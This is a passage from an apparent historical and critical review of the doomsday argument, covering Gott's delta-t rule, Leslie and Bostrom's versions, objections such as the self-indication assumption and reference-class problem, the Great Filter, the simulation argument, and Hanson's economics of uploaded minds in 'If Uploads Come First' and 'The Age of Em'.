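4. If f is 0.025, the future is 0.975/0.025 = 39 times the past. If f is 0.975, it is 1/39 of the past.

With 95 per cent confidence, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For other levels of confidence, the same reasoning gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that the future will last more than Y times as long as the past.

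Gott (1993) took *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. He divided and multiplied that age by 39 to estimate that our species has between about 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. He found this range reassuringly normal for a species, since the average mammal species lasts two million years and *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million.

On the day his paper came out, Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within their predicted ranges. *The Will Rogers Follies* had been open 757 days and lasted another 101. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open 24 days and lasted another 765. Three mathematicians at Southampton tried the rule on Britain's Conservative government, which had been in office for 14 years, and predicted that it would last at least 4.3 more months but less than 546 more years. It lost power three and a half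 years later. These successes are not very impressive, because the top of the range is more than 1,500 times the bottom, and because only the eight shows still running in 1997 could still exceed their upper limits.

The rule does not apply when there is something special about the moment of observation. Wedding guests cannot use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they have come to see it begin. Gott thought that our own moment was not special in this way, even if our century seems remarkable for its inventions. He answered the objection that intelligent machines or genetic engineering will let our line last a billion years by arguing that nearly everyone in such a future would be born after the invention, and that those who expect it must ask themselves, "Why am I not an intelligent machine". This sets him against Moravec and others who counted on machine descendants.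 He concluded from his argument that people should settle Mars soon, while they still had a space programme.

### Years or births

Leslie and Gott both assume that we are not at an unusual place in human history, so writers often treat their arguments as one. But Leslie's argument needs a prior probability of extinction based on the known dangers, whereas Gott's rule uses only how long something has already existed. Bostrom thought this was a fatal flaw in Gott's rule, because we also know a good deal about the threats to humanity.

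The two can nevertheless be reconciled. Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later said he had used a particular "vague" prior, in which the probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N. This makes a total between 1 trillion and 10 trillion as likely as one between 10 trillion and 100 trillion. In their general formula, the doomsday correction multiplies this prior by another 1/N, so the posterior is proportional to 1/N². The chance that the total exceeds x times the number so far is then 1/x. Setting x to 1 + Y gives Gott's formula exactly. His rule is therefore a special case of the Carter-Leslie argument, for someone who knows nothing about the dangers and considers every order of magnitude equally likely for the total.

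Counting births instead of years makes a larger practical difference. Gott's best-known result is in years, but Bostrom argues that the random draw should be over births, because the population has grown so much that a random human is much more likely to live late in our history than early. With 60 billion births so far, the rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. To convert births into years, he supposes that the population levels off at 12 billion and that people live for 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. The 95 per cent range is then from about ten years to about 15,600, compared with Gott's range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

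Counting years and counting births give even more different results over the five centuries that concerned Leslie. Five hundred years is 1/400 of the human past, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in that time at about 0.25 per cent. This is far below the 5 per cent Leslie started with before applying any doomsday argument. The same 500 years would bring another 75 billion births, 1.25 times as many as in the whole past, which raises the chance to about 56 per cent. The duration version is therefore no evidence of imminent danger, and any alarm has to come from counting people. Gott himself counted people instead of years when he discussed colonising the galaxy. He put our chance of doing so at about one in a billion, because it would mean that we were among the first billionth of all humans.

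### From Carter's lectures to the newspapers

Brandon Carter, who had introduced the term "anthropic principle" in the 1970s, first thought of the doomsday argument. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography on the far future of the universe, dates this to the early 1980s and notes that he did not publish it. Kopf and colleagues refer to "largely unpublished lectures". In the paper he did publish, Carter and McCrea (1983), *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, he applied similar reasoning to the past but did not discuss the future of humankind. Intelligent life took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, a large part of the roughly ten billion years that the Sun will shine steadily. Carter inferred that such evolution usually takes far longer than a star allows, and that observers like us are therefore rare.

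Leslie had to reconstruct the rest of Carter's argument. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, he described himself as working "only from rumours about how Carter was running it", and he added the urns himself. The paper uses Carter's published reasoning to build a more cautious version, in which the rival hypotheses are theories about what fraction of species like ours die out early. Starting from even odds, the urn version makes early extinction 99.9 per cent likely. The cautious version gives between 66 and 97 per cent in the paper's four worked examples, depending on how a person's beliefs about that fraction are spread. In 2004 Carter called the conclusion "rather obvious" and credited Leslie in particular with developing it.

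Leslie was the first to publish the argument, in 1989. According to Gott's reference list, that article appeared in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society, where few philosophers would have seen it. Leslie published a version in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1990 and a longer one in *Mind* in 1992. By July 1994, Kopf and colleagues could cite sixteen of his publications on the subject. The physicist Holger Nielsen also published a version in 1989, though Bostrom suspected that he might have got the idea from Frank Tipler, who had passed it on to Leslie. Gott worked out his own version independently, but he cited Nielsen and three of Leslie's articles when he published it.

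Gott's paper, in the issue of Nature dated 27 May 1993, brought the subject into the newspapers. Science Musings' *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993), a column from 7 June, records the headlines. The New York Times ran "Limits Seen on Human Existence", and the Associated Press went further with "Repent, The End of the World May be Nearer Than You Think". The second headline was a poor summary of the paper, which gave humanity a 97.5 per cent chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years. The columnist explained the calculation well by comparing human history to a hundred-page phone book, in which your name has a 95 per cent chance of falling between pages 2.5 and 97.5. He complained that we could already learn as much about how long species last from the fossil record. He guessed that people would create intelligence superior to their own in far less than 5,100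 years, and perhaps in less than a hundred.

The American Physical Society was less polite about Gott's argument in its news digest. An item preserved on the web page *The Copernican Principle* (1993) joked that one can ignore an article in Nature but has to take it seriously once it reaches the science pages of the New York Times. It reduced Gott's discovery to the fact that things are 95 per cent likely to be in the middle 95 per cent of their lifetimes. Gott still kept explaining the idea to reporters. Glanz (2000) wrote in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* that he, like many science journalists, had received "the delta-t lecture", named after the symbol for an interval of time.

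Leslie reached a general audience three years after Gott, with a more alarming claim. His February 1996 newspaper article presented the doomsday argument, which he credited to Carter and Gott, as a reason to take all the dangers on his list more seriously. His book followed in March. Times Higher Education then advertised an online discussion with him about the argument and threats to humanity, which ran throughout June on Routledge's website and cost $25 to join. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected to the argument in Nature the same year, and Carter later attributed Dyson's resistance to wishful thinking.

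## Objections to the doomsday argument and its effect on the study of extinction

Carter attributed Dyson's resistance to wishful thinking, but other critics worked through the mathematics and still thought the argument failed. They disagreed about why, and Bostrom wrote in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book, that he had met over a hundred objections, many of which contradicted one another.

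### People who might not have existed

The balls in an urn exist whether or not anyone draws them, but a person might never have been born. A humanity of 200 trillion people offers a thousand times as many chances of being born as a humanity of 200 billion. Someone who exists therefore seems to have evidence for the larger total before they even think about their birth rank. Bostrom calls this rule the self-indication assumption. It tells people to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would exist if it were true. Someone who starts with a 1 per cent probability of Doom Soon would reason as follows:

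1. The prior odds on Doom Soon are 1 to 99.
2. Weighted by the number of people, the odds become 1 × 200 billion to 99 × 200 trillion, or 1 to 99,000.
3. A birth rank of 60 billion is 1,000 times as probable if doom comes soon, so the odds rise to 1,000 to 99,000, which is 1 to 99.

The probability of Doom Soon is back at 1 per cent. Any other totals would give the same result, because step 3 divides by the numbers that step 2 multiplied by. Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, published a version of this objection in 1992, and Kopf and colleagues proved that the cancellation is exact two years later.

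Bostrom replied that the assumption looks attractive only when the doomsday argument cancels its effect. He imagined physicists in 2100 with two equally good theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and so must be about a trillion times as likely. No doomsday argument can cancel this boost, because nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe is infinite, if there was any chance of that to begin with.

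Olum defended the assumption with a thought experiment in which an experimenter tosses a coin and puts people from a large pool of volunteers into numbered rooms, ten if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. A volunteer who finds herself in a room should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails gave her 100 times the chance of being picked. If she then learns that her number is between 1 and 10, she should think heads and tails equally likely. She should favour heads, as the doomsday argument would have it, only if the experimenter had promised to include her however the coin landed. The experimenter can promise this to at most ten people, since only ten are picked if the coin lands heads. Olum saw no reason to think that anyone's existence was guaranteed in this way.

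Olum accepted that the presumptuous philosopher is right if the two theories really were equally likely before anyone counted observers. But he suggested that a theory might lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. If a stranger asks for a dollar and promises ten million tomorrow, most people keep the dollar, so they must trust a promise less as it gets larger. A similar penalty on large universes would avoid the philosopher's conclusion. But if long human futures also lost probability in proportion to their populations, the penalty would cancel step 2 of the calculation above and leave the full doomsday shift in place. Olum would have to explain why the penalty applies to universes and not to futures.

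The two sides agree about cases in which all the people are real. Suppose we knew of a million alien civilisations that will each have 200 billion members and a million that will each have 200 trillion. Most people would then be in large civilisations. That would be a reason to think ours is large, but our early position would exactly cancel that reason. Bostrom accepts this calculation and calls the general rule against ignoring members of the reference class the no-outsider requirement. Merely suspecting that aliens exist does not counter the doomsday argument, because we do not know how many of their civilisations end early. Olum would treat people who might have existed the same way as these real aliens, but Bostrom would not. The Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković sided with Bostrom in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* and concluded that critics of the doomsday argument needed a different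 objection.

### Would uploads count?

In the 1999 draft of *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, his reply to critics, Bostrom called the choice of reference class an unsolved and serious problem for anyone who accepts the argument. The problem arises, for example, if the last biological human dies in 2200 and 200 trillion uploads live afterwards. If uploads belong in the reference class, our position before all of them is surprising, and the argument counts against this future as heavily as it counts against human colonies across the galaxy. If they do not belong, the class ends in 2200, and the argument favours this future over one in which 200 trillion biological humans live. The apparent prediction of doom would then be compatible with a prosperous society of uploads. *The Doomsday Argument* includes this as one possible reading of the result, in which humans turn into posthumans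 before vastly more humans have been born.

Leslie thought the choice made little difference. He wrote that the next few centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and that there was little chance people would by then have moved human thinking into machines they would call human. Bostrom replied that he and many others who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of the twenty-first century.

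Leslie also proposed that each person could choose a class to suit their question, just as someone drawing coloured balls may count only the red ones or everything from pink to purple. Bostrom tried this with the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. If this group will last exactly as long as humanity, then the end of both by 2100 is a single event, but counting all humans gives one probability for it and counting only those who know of the discovery gives another. Leslie hoped that adjusting the prior would remove such conflicts, but the prior for that event is the same in both calculations.

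Olum illustrated the same difficulty with an example in which God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. A human who finds herself in one of the first ten rooms should think heads 99 per cent likely if chimpanzees are in her reference class, and 50 per cent likely if they are not. Her estimate of how the coin landed therefore depends on how clever she thinks chimpanzees are, even though she knows that she is not one.

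Hanson raised a related objection in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*. He wrote that the argument's supporters ask us to imagine having forgotten who we are, without saying how much we should forget. A person who still remembers living in a city on Earth is in a very different position from one who cannot rule out being a hunter-gatherer or a computer mind in space. He and Bostrom had argued about this on a mailing list, where Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Example*, defended imagined amnesia as a way to find the smallest acceptable reference class. This modest claim leaves open how large the class can be.

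The most recent attempt to dispose of the problem is by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They describe a reasoner called Alice by everything she remembers, including her birth rank, k. If N humans ever live, the probability of her evidence has two factors:

probability that Alice exists × probability of being Alice, given that she exists = ε × 1/N, for N ≥ k

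Here ε is the tiny chance that the person born at rank k has exactly her biography. Only one place in the sequence has that rank, so her chance of existing does not grow with N, and the self-indication assumption has no basis. The 1/N of the doomsday argument remains. The statistician Radford Neal had proposed in 2006 to use only the first factor, which removes the doomsday shift. Brewer and colleagues object that this makes people presumptuous about aliens. In their example, a woman who has spent her life in a prison cell could infer from her own existence, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They accept a mild doomsday shift to avoid that conclusion, the same trade-off that Olum and Bostrom had argued over.

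Brewer and colleagues also claim that the choice of reference class does not substantively affect the conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. They compare drawing Alice from our species with drawing her from the whole genus *Homo*. The two formulas differ only by f, the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species. This difference does not affect an estimate of the size of the genus, but by their own account it does affect an estimate of the size of the species. Nobody knows the corresponding fraction for biological humans and uploads. Brewer and colleagues present their case as intuitive and leave the formal theory to a later paper.

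### The exchange in *Mind*

In *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument*, Korb and Oliver (1998) argued that the argument broke elementary rules of induction. Bostrom replied a year later and sorted their remarks into five objections.

Korb and Oliver began by requiring that a good method do better than tossing a coin. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. The first 499 are wrong and the other 501 are right, which Korb and Oliver called "a lousy track record". Bostrom pointed out that they had made everyone bet on the boldest claim a believer would accept at even odds, so about half the predictions should be right. If each person instead predicts a total of at most three times their rank, 667 are right, and if they predict at most thirty times, 967 are right.

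Korb and Oliver's second objection was that the argument implies that someone who has known about it for one minute should expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom replied that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is so small that even a large shift leaves it small. The case also breaks the no-outsider requirement, because we know roughly how long other people live.

They then objected that one observation is far too small a sample to outweigh the prior, unless someone has artificially reduced the possibilities to two. Bostrom showed that a single draw can make even the least likely of many hypotheses probable. For example, a person who learned that their birth rank was 200 billion would have to reject every hypothesis on which fewer people than that will ever live. This proves that one observation can be strong evidence, but not that a birth rank of 60 billion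 is. The general formula of Kopf and colleagues is a better guide to the strength of that evidence, since it shows which priors the argument would change much.

The fourth objection was that one can postpone doom as far as one likes by considering larger possible values for the total number of humans. Korb and Oliver gave equal probability to every total up to 2,048 billion and found that the expected total, after the doomsday correction, was 562 billion. Bostrom answered that if this worked, anyone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have calmed down by thinking of larger populations. He also calculated that the correction cut the expected total by over 43 per cent, from 994 billion. His starting figure is slightly wrong, because 994 billion is the expected number of people still to be born. The expected total is 1,054 billion, so the cut is about 47 per cent, which makes his case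 stronger.

Finally, Korb and Oliver objected that nobody is a random human, because our genes tie us to a particular place in evolution. Peter Coles, writing as telescoper, similarly says that an alien geneticist could tell from his DNA that he is an early human. Bostrom replied that genes are only another way of finding out one's birth rank, just as wearing contact lenses shows that one lives after 1900. He borrowed an example from Leslie in which someone plans to rear three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex much later. A woman who learns that she is one of them should bet that the large group is female, even though her genes made her female in either case, because if everyone in the experiment bets that their own sex is the larger group, five thousand win and three lose.

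Korb and Oliver replied briefly in *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (1999), noting that the advantage over coin-tossing shrinks toward zero as the population grows. That is true only of the even-odds bet. Bostrom made the stronger case in the exchange, but he had defended the argument only against these five objections, and in his abstract he asked for further work on "what, if anything, is wrong" with it.

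### Caves and the age of things

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, criticised Gott's rule in *Contemporary Physics* in 2000. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, he independently found two faults that Bostrom had pointed out in 1997. Gott ignored what else we know about a thing and overlooked that longer-lasting things are more likely to be there when somebody looks.

To illustrate the first fault, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule makes each of these an even bet, but a dog that old is unlikely to double its age. Olum applied Gott's vague prior over orders of magnitude to the Berlin Wall. With the upper limit that Gott recommended, 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years, the chance that a new wall would last between one year and 100,000 years was only about one in a million.

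The second fault can be shown mathematically. Suppose a thing lasts T years. If it is standing when a random visitor arrives, the chance that the visitor finds it at a particular age is proportional to 1/T. But the chance that it is standing then is proportional to T. The two factors cancel, so its age shows only that it has lasted at least that long. For example, an old radioactive atom is just as likely to decay in the next year as a new one of the same kind.

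Gott's predictions about Broadway succeeded because his two mistakes roughly cancelled each other. Olum looked up the shows that opened there between 1970 and 1990 and found that, after a peak at 50 to 100 days, the number of shows fell with running time in a way that nearly reproduces Gott's formula once the second fault is corrected. The mistakes did not cancel for new shows. Gott's rule gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 more days, but in the records the figure was 78 per cent.

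Caves's first criticism does not apply to Leslie, who insisted on a prior based on known dangers. The second, as Olum noticed, resembles the self-indication assumption, but it is easier to accept for the Berlin Wall because Gott could have visited Berlin in 1950 and found no wall, whereas nobody could observe their own nonexistence.

### Dice that nobody has thrown yet

Leslie himself thought that his argument would be much weaker if the future were not yet fixed. He explained why with the Shooting Room story, which telescoper retells. Ten people enter a room and someone throws two dice. On a double six, everyone in the room is shot and the story ends. On any other throw, they leave and a group ten times as large comes in. When the double six comes, about 90 per cent of all the people who have entered are in the room. A person who thinks of herself as a random member of the whole crowd should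 therefore expect to die, even though the chance of a double six is only 1 in 36.

Leslie answered that it depends on whether the result of the dice is already settled when she walks in. If it is, she should think she is probably in the last group. If it is truly undetermined, the correct figure is 1 in 36, because there is not yet any fact about which group will be last. Similarly, if future chance events will decide whether there are 200 billion people or 200 trillion, our birth rank cannot be evidence of the total, because there is no fact yet about what the total is.

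This is a large concession for someone whose main worries included wars, accidents and terrorists. The standard interpretation of quantum theory makes some events truly random, though nobody knows how far this affects human history. In the "many worlds" interpretation nothing is random, but every outcome happens somewhere. Olum notes that small and large populations would then both exist, and that even supporters agree the argument would then fail. So on Leslie's own terms, the argument has its full force only if there is one world and its future is settled. In a footnote to *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom simply says that he does not accept that indeterminism would weaken the argument.

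### Bostrom's position in 2002

Bostrom spent a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* refuting critics of the doomsday argument, although he had written a chapter earlier, "I think DA ultimately fails". He had also told readers not to dismiss it for the wrong reasons. He wanted to keep the self-sampling assumption because he thought science needed it. In a large enough universe, some observer will see almost anything by chance, so scientists can test a cosmological theory only by asking what a typical observer would see.

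But the same assumption led to results that he found hard to believe. In one example, which Olum retells, a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding without killing everyone. People firmly resolve to colonise space if it explodes and to keep their population small if it does not. An explosion would then make them extraordinarily early among all humans, so by doomsday reasoning it is unlikely. The same conclusion follows if the star has already exploded, or failed to, and the light has not yet reached them, so making a plan would seem to change the probability of a past event.

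To solve this, Bostrom applied the assumption to observer-moments, which are short stretches of a person's life, and let the reference class depend on what the person knows at that moment. For example, before the woman in cubicle 7 opens the door, she should reason as one of all the people who do not know their number. Once she has read the number, she may compare herself only with people who have read the same one. She would be among them whether the coin landed heads or tails, so she can stay at even odds. People who know that they live early in the twenty-first century can likewise leave humans of the far future out of their class, and then their birth rank favours neither total.

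The reasoning is therefore sound where the evidence leaves people unsure which observer they are. The doomsday argument also requires us to class ourselves with people who know that they live at a different time, and Bostrom found no reason why we must. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument* he called the argument inconclusive. He was right to, because he admitted that the choice of class is partly subjective, and someone who prefers a class of all humans can still believe that doom is more likely than it looks. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) replied to Olum that one can consistently reject both the argument and the assumption.

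### Two more indirect arguments

In *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson also assessed humanity's prospects without examining any particular danger. He started from the observation that nobody seems to have colonised our part of the universe. He listed the steps from a suitable planet to colonisation, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex, many-celled animals and tool use. Humanity has taken every step except the last, colonisation itself. Hanson reasoned that at least one step must be very improbable, and asked whether it is behind us or ahead of us.

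If there are ten billion habitable planets in the galaxy and one in a thousand produces a species like ours, then ten million civilisations have reached our stage. If none of them has spread, the chance of going further from here is probably no better than about one in ten million. If ours is the only planet to have got this far, the lack of any sign of other civilisations is not evidence about our future. Bostrom gave the example in 1997 of life that arose independently on Mars, which would make it more likely that the obstacle lies ahead of us.

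The Great Filter argument does not depend on our birth rank, and astronomers and biologists can investigate its premises. It also poses a problem for people who use the self-indication assumption to avoid the doomsday argument. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) explains that this assumption leads us to expect a universe crowded with civilisations, yet we see no sign of them. The paper infers that something may be suppressing observers, and counts this as tacit support for its own model of destructive infections that spread through space. If the suppression happens after a civilisation reaches our stage, we have a different reason to expect doom. Olum had wondered in a footnote why we do not find ourselves in a galaxy full of intelligent species, and suggested that the size of the universe might matter more than the number of species per galaxy.

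The simulation argument, which Bostrom published in full in 2003, concerns computers that can run detailed simulations of past people. Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and N the average number that each of them runs. If every simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of people like us who are simulated is

pN / (pN + 1)

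If one civilisation in a thousand gets that far and each of these runs a million simulations, pN is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of such people are simulated. Anyone who thinks that we are probably not in a simulation must therefore hold that p or N is extremely small. Either almost all civilisations at our stage die out or stagnate before they have such computers, or almost none of those that have them use them in this way. The argument is relevant to extinction because of the first possibility, but it cannot establish extinction by itself because the second may be true instead.

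Bostrom had already summarised the simulation argument in *Existential Risks*, where he listed the shutdown of our simulation as a possible cause of extinction alongside nuclear war. He conceded that this might seem frivolous but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless someone refuted the argument. The simulation argument needs a weaker premise than the doomsday argument because simulated and unsimulated people have the same experiences and cannot tell which they are, whereas we know that we were not born in the year 3000.

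### Did the argument lead people to study extinction?

Leslie said in his 2025 interview that he became interested in extinction when Tipler told him about Carter's argument, and he published on it seven years before his survey of dangers. The argument also gave him a reason to do the survey, which supplied the prior probability of extinction used in the argument.

Bostrom wrote *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* in 1996. In July 1997 he raised the subject with fellow transhumanists in a message headed *The Doomsday Argument*, calling the argument "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists hoped for an enormous posthuman future, and the argument made such a future look improbable. Bostrom therefore took it up at least partly because it threatened his hopes. He later gave it a chapter in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects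 and Probability*, and then in *Anthropic Bias*.

Bostrom's papers on the doomsday argument do refer to work on the dangers themselves. His 1999 reply in *Mind* cites Leslie's survey for the risks that should determine the prior, and a footnote in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* cites his own *Existential Risks* for the most likely ways humanity could die out. He and Ćirković later thanked Leslie for getting them interested in extreme risks. This is good evidence of Leslie's influence, but his book contained both the argument and the catalogue of dangers, and the acknowledgment doesn't show which of them prompted their interest. Bostrom also knew about self-replicating machines and superintelligence from the transhumanists, so he might well have written about extinction without the doomsday argument.

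Most of the people who wrote about the argument did not go on to study extinction. Olum's paper moves from doomsday to quantum cosmology, and Caves focused on the proper use of probability. The reviews that Routledge quotes for Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* recommend it to philosophers of science and students of cosmology. The argument reappeared much later in global priorities research, after the study of extinction had gained its own institutes and literature. *Doomsday rings twice*, by Mogensen, examined Sagan and Leslie's view that we live in an exceptionally dangerous period.

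In Hanson's case, the only evidence that the doomsday argument influenced his work is the order of dates. He debated the argument with Bostrom in 1998 as a critic, and his Great Filter starts from the absence of any sign of alien life. His first essay on the future of machine minds had appeared in 1994, and it shows no influence from Carter or Leslie.

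## Robin Hanson's 1994 essay on a world of uploaded minds

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen to wages, wealth and politics if people learned to copy a human mind onto a computer before anyone could write an equally intelligent program. He published the essay in *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine. Most of the future looked like fog to him, but he thought this change would be sudden and its consequences clear. He could also apply ordinary economics to it, since uploads would want and fear much the same things as their originals. His argument has six steps:

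1. Designing intelligence from scratch is very hard, so computers may match the power of the brain well before programmers know how to use it.
2. Engineers may meanwhile learn to copy a brain part by part, without knowing how the whole produces thought.
3. Uploads would be productive workers, so investors would pay to create them.
4. Copying an upload is as easy as copying other software, so the supply of workers would explode and wages would fall.
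5. The minds most willing to live on low wages would make the most copies, and their values would spread.
6. Total wealth would still rise, so everyone could gain if societies shared it sensibly.

Hanson compared the second step to moving a program to a new kind of computer. An engineer can do this without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, she would need a good enough model of each small unit, such as a synapse or a nerve cell, and a record of how the units connect. Hanson argued that such models must exist because ordinary physics is finite and local, and because a brain keeps working when slightly disturbed. His only evidence for the first step was his impression from nine years of AI research, and he acknowledged that many researchers disagreed.

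### From one lawyer to a million

To explain the fall in wages, Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who does not mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can start out in debt for its brain and body if its wages will cover the repayments. It needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once.

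The following figures are invented for illustration. Clients spend $1 billion a year on contract law, however many lawyers there are. Running an upload costs $1,000 a year, including loan repayments. Two uploaded lawyers, Ann and Beth, are equally good. Ann will make copies only if each copy has at least $1,000 a year left after running costs, while Beth will accept $100.

| Contract lawyers | Yearly pay of each | Left after running costs |
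|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 909,000 | $1,100 | $100 |

Ann and Beth both start copying themselves, since a new lawyer can earn a hundred times what she costs. Ann stops at 500,000 lawyers. Beth continues until pay falls to $1,100, which Ann's copies won't accept and a biological lawyer can't live on, so almost every contract lawyer is now a copy of Beth. Pay has fallen by 99 per cent and is now 10 per cent above the cost of running a copy. Clients get about 91 times as much legal work for their money.

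Beth and her copies could stop this by agreeing to limit their numbers and keep the price up. Hanson therefore assumed there would be enough willing uploads to make such a conspiracy fail. He also expected some delay because new workers have to learn each job from colleagues. Early uploads would also have poor bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs for longer than programmers.

### Which minds would multiply

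Hanson did not think that many of today's capable people would work for a bare living. If everyone's values stayed as they are, copying would stop while wages were still comfortable. But willingness to work for little would determine who got copied. Natural selection already favours people who want large families, such as the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. It takes many generations to change a population, though. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories made hardware, and a copy would share its original's values far more exactly than a child shares its parents'. Lenders would speed up the process by looking for the candidates most likely to repay them.

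Hanson expected that, in the long run, selection would favour whichever family of copies earned the best return on its money. Families that copied too little would shrink as a share of the population, as would those that copied recklessly because they liked the company. He therefore did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. They would keep any leisure that made them more productive and give up the rest. He also expected them to lose much of their fear of death. A copy that ran out of money would have to leave its hardware, and a mind that saw this as no worse than forgetting a drunken party could take profitable risks that others would refuse. Bostrom later included evolution away from what people value in his list of existential risks.

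### Why Hanson preferred taxes to a ban

Total wealth should rise because the economy would have many more workers, each producing at least enough to repay the cost of making them. In the example above, about $909 million of the $1 billion that used to go to lawyers now pays for hardware, power and loans, so people who own shares in the lenders and manufacturers gain. Hanson wrote that most people could stop working and still grow richer if they held roughly the same mix of assets as everyone else.

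That condition is hard to meet because Hanson thought most wealth consisted of people's ability to work. He suggested that workers sell part of their future wages in return for shares, and advised his readers to buy mutual funds and property. He also foresaw that many people would do nothing and later demand that politicians rescue them. He wanted governments then to tax uploads and copying and give the money to the losers. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He conceded in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

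Hanson opposed a ban for three reasons. First, without a world government, some country would develop uploads anyway, and even with one, people could make copies in secret. Second, computers would keep improving during a ban, so the first uploads would be faster and cheaper to copy when they came, and a few dozen of them might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. Third, the delay would make the change more sudden and so more likely to cause unrest. The first reason is weaker than it looks. Even if Beth were copied in secret, her copies would reduce wages only by selling legal work to the public, and a government could inspect the firms that sold it.

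Hanson thought that the best protection against a violent takeover was to let uploads live, work and borrow alongside everyone else. Short people do not kill tall people, he argued, because they have tall friends and do not know which group would be killed next. He warned against taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as property. A government would therefore have to tax uploads enough to compensate everyone who had lost their wages, but not so much that the uploads rebelled.

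### The Age of Em

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he called uploads "ems". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander summarised it in *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to roughly the price of renting the hardware, and most ems are copies of a few exceptionally productive people. An employer can let a surgeon have one good night's sleep, copy her at the start of each shift and delete the copy when it tires. An em with little money can retire by running more slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, savings of $10 at 1 per cent interest pay for a thousandth of that speed forever, which is about one week of experience every twenty years. Biological humans live off their investments. The economy doubles every month, a figure that Hanson based partly on the history of growth.

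Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, made ten criticisms in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It. One was that fast ems would live through millennia in a single human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within that year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the first year or two. This is a large concession, because most of the gains he promised to ordinary people depend on their keeping what they own.

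### Owned or free

Caplan also argued that ems would be slaves. In the steps quoted in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he assumed that neither the public nor the law would regard ems as human, so people would control whom they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in. In the rest of his argument, published on Econlib (2016), he wrote that the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an employer does not know what they can do. With ems, the employer could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and seeing what they achieve. He could then threaten all the others with terrible pain if they do less. Because owners would choose docile minds to copy, they would have little reason to fear a rebellion.

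Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, another Overcoming Bias post. He found that owners used pain to make slaves row galleys, dig silver and pick cotton, but gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and often a share of their earnings. He argued that most ems would have complex jobs, so a lender could get as much work out of a free em in debt as an owner could out of a slave. The first volunteers would also come from a world that forbids slavery. He added that slaves were usually a minority, and put them at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. His figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved.

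Hanson's history is good evidence that torture is a poor way to get creative work out of people, though Caplan had already pointed out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked well in fear of execution. But this history cannot refute Caplan's point about information, because no slave owner could test a worker's limits on duplicates. Hanson also admitted that if the law allowed slavery, the copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector. In 1994 he had warned that pirates might steal one copy of an upload and torture millions of duplicates into working for them.

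The prediction about wages would be nearly the same whether uploads were free or enslaved. Free uploads in debt would earn slightly more than their running costs, and slaves would receive only enough to cover those costs. But the moral question depends on whether uploads are free, because Hanson defended low wages by arguing that uploads would choose them.

### Wanting a hard life

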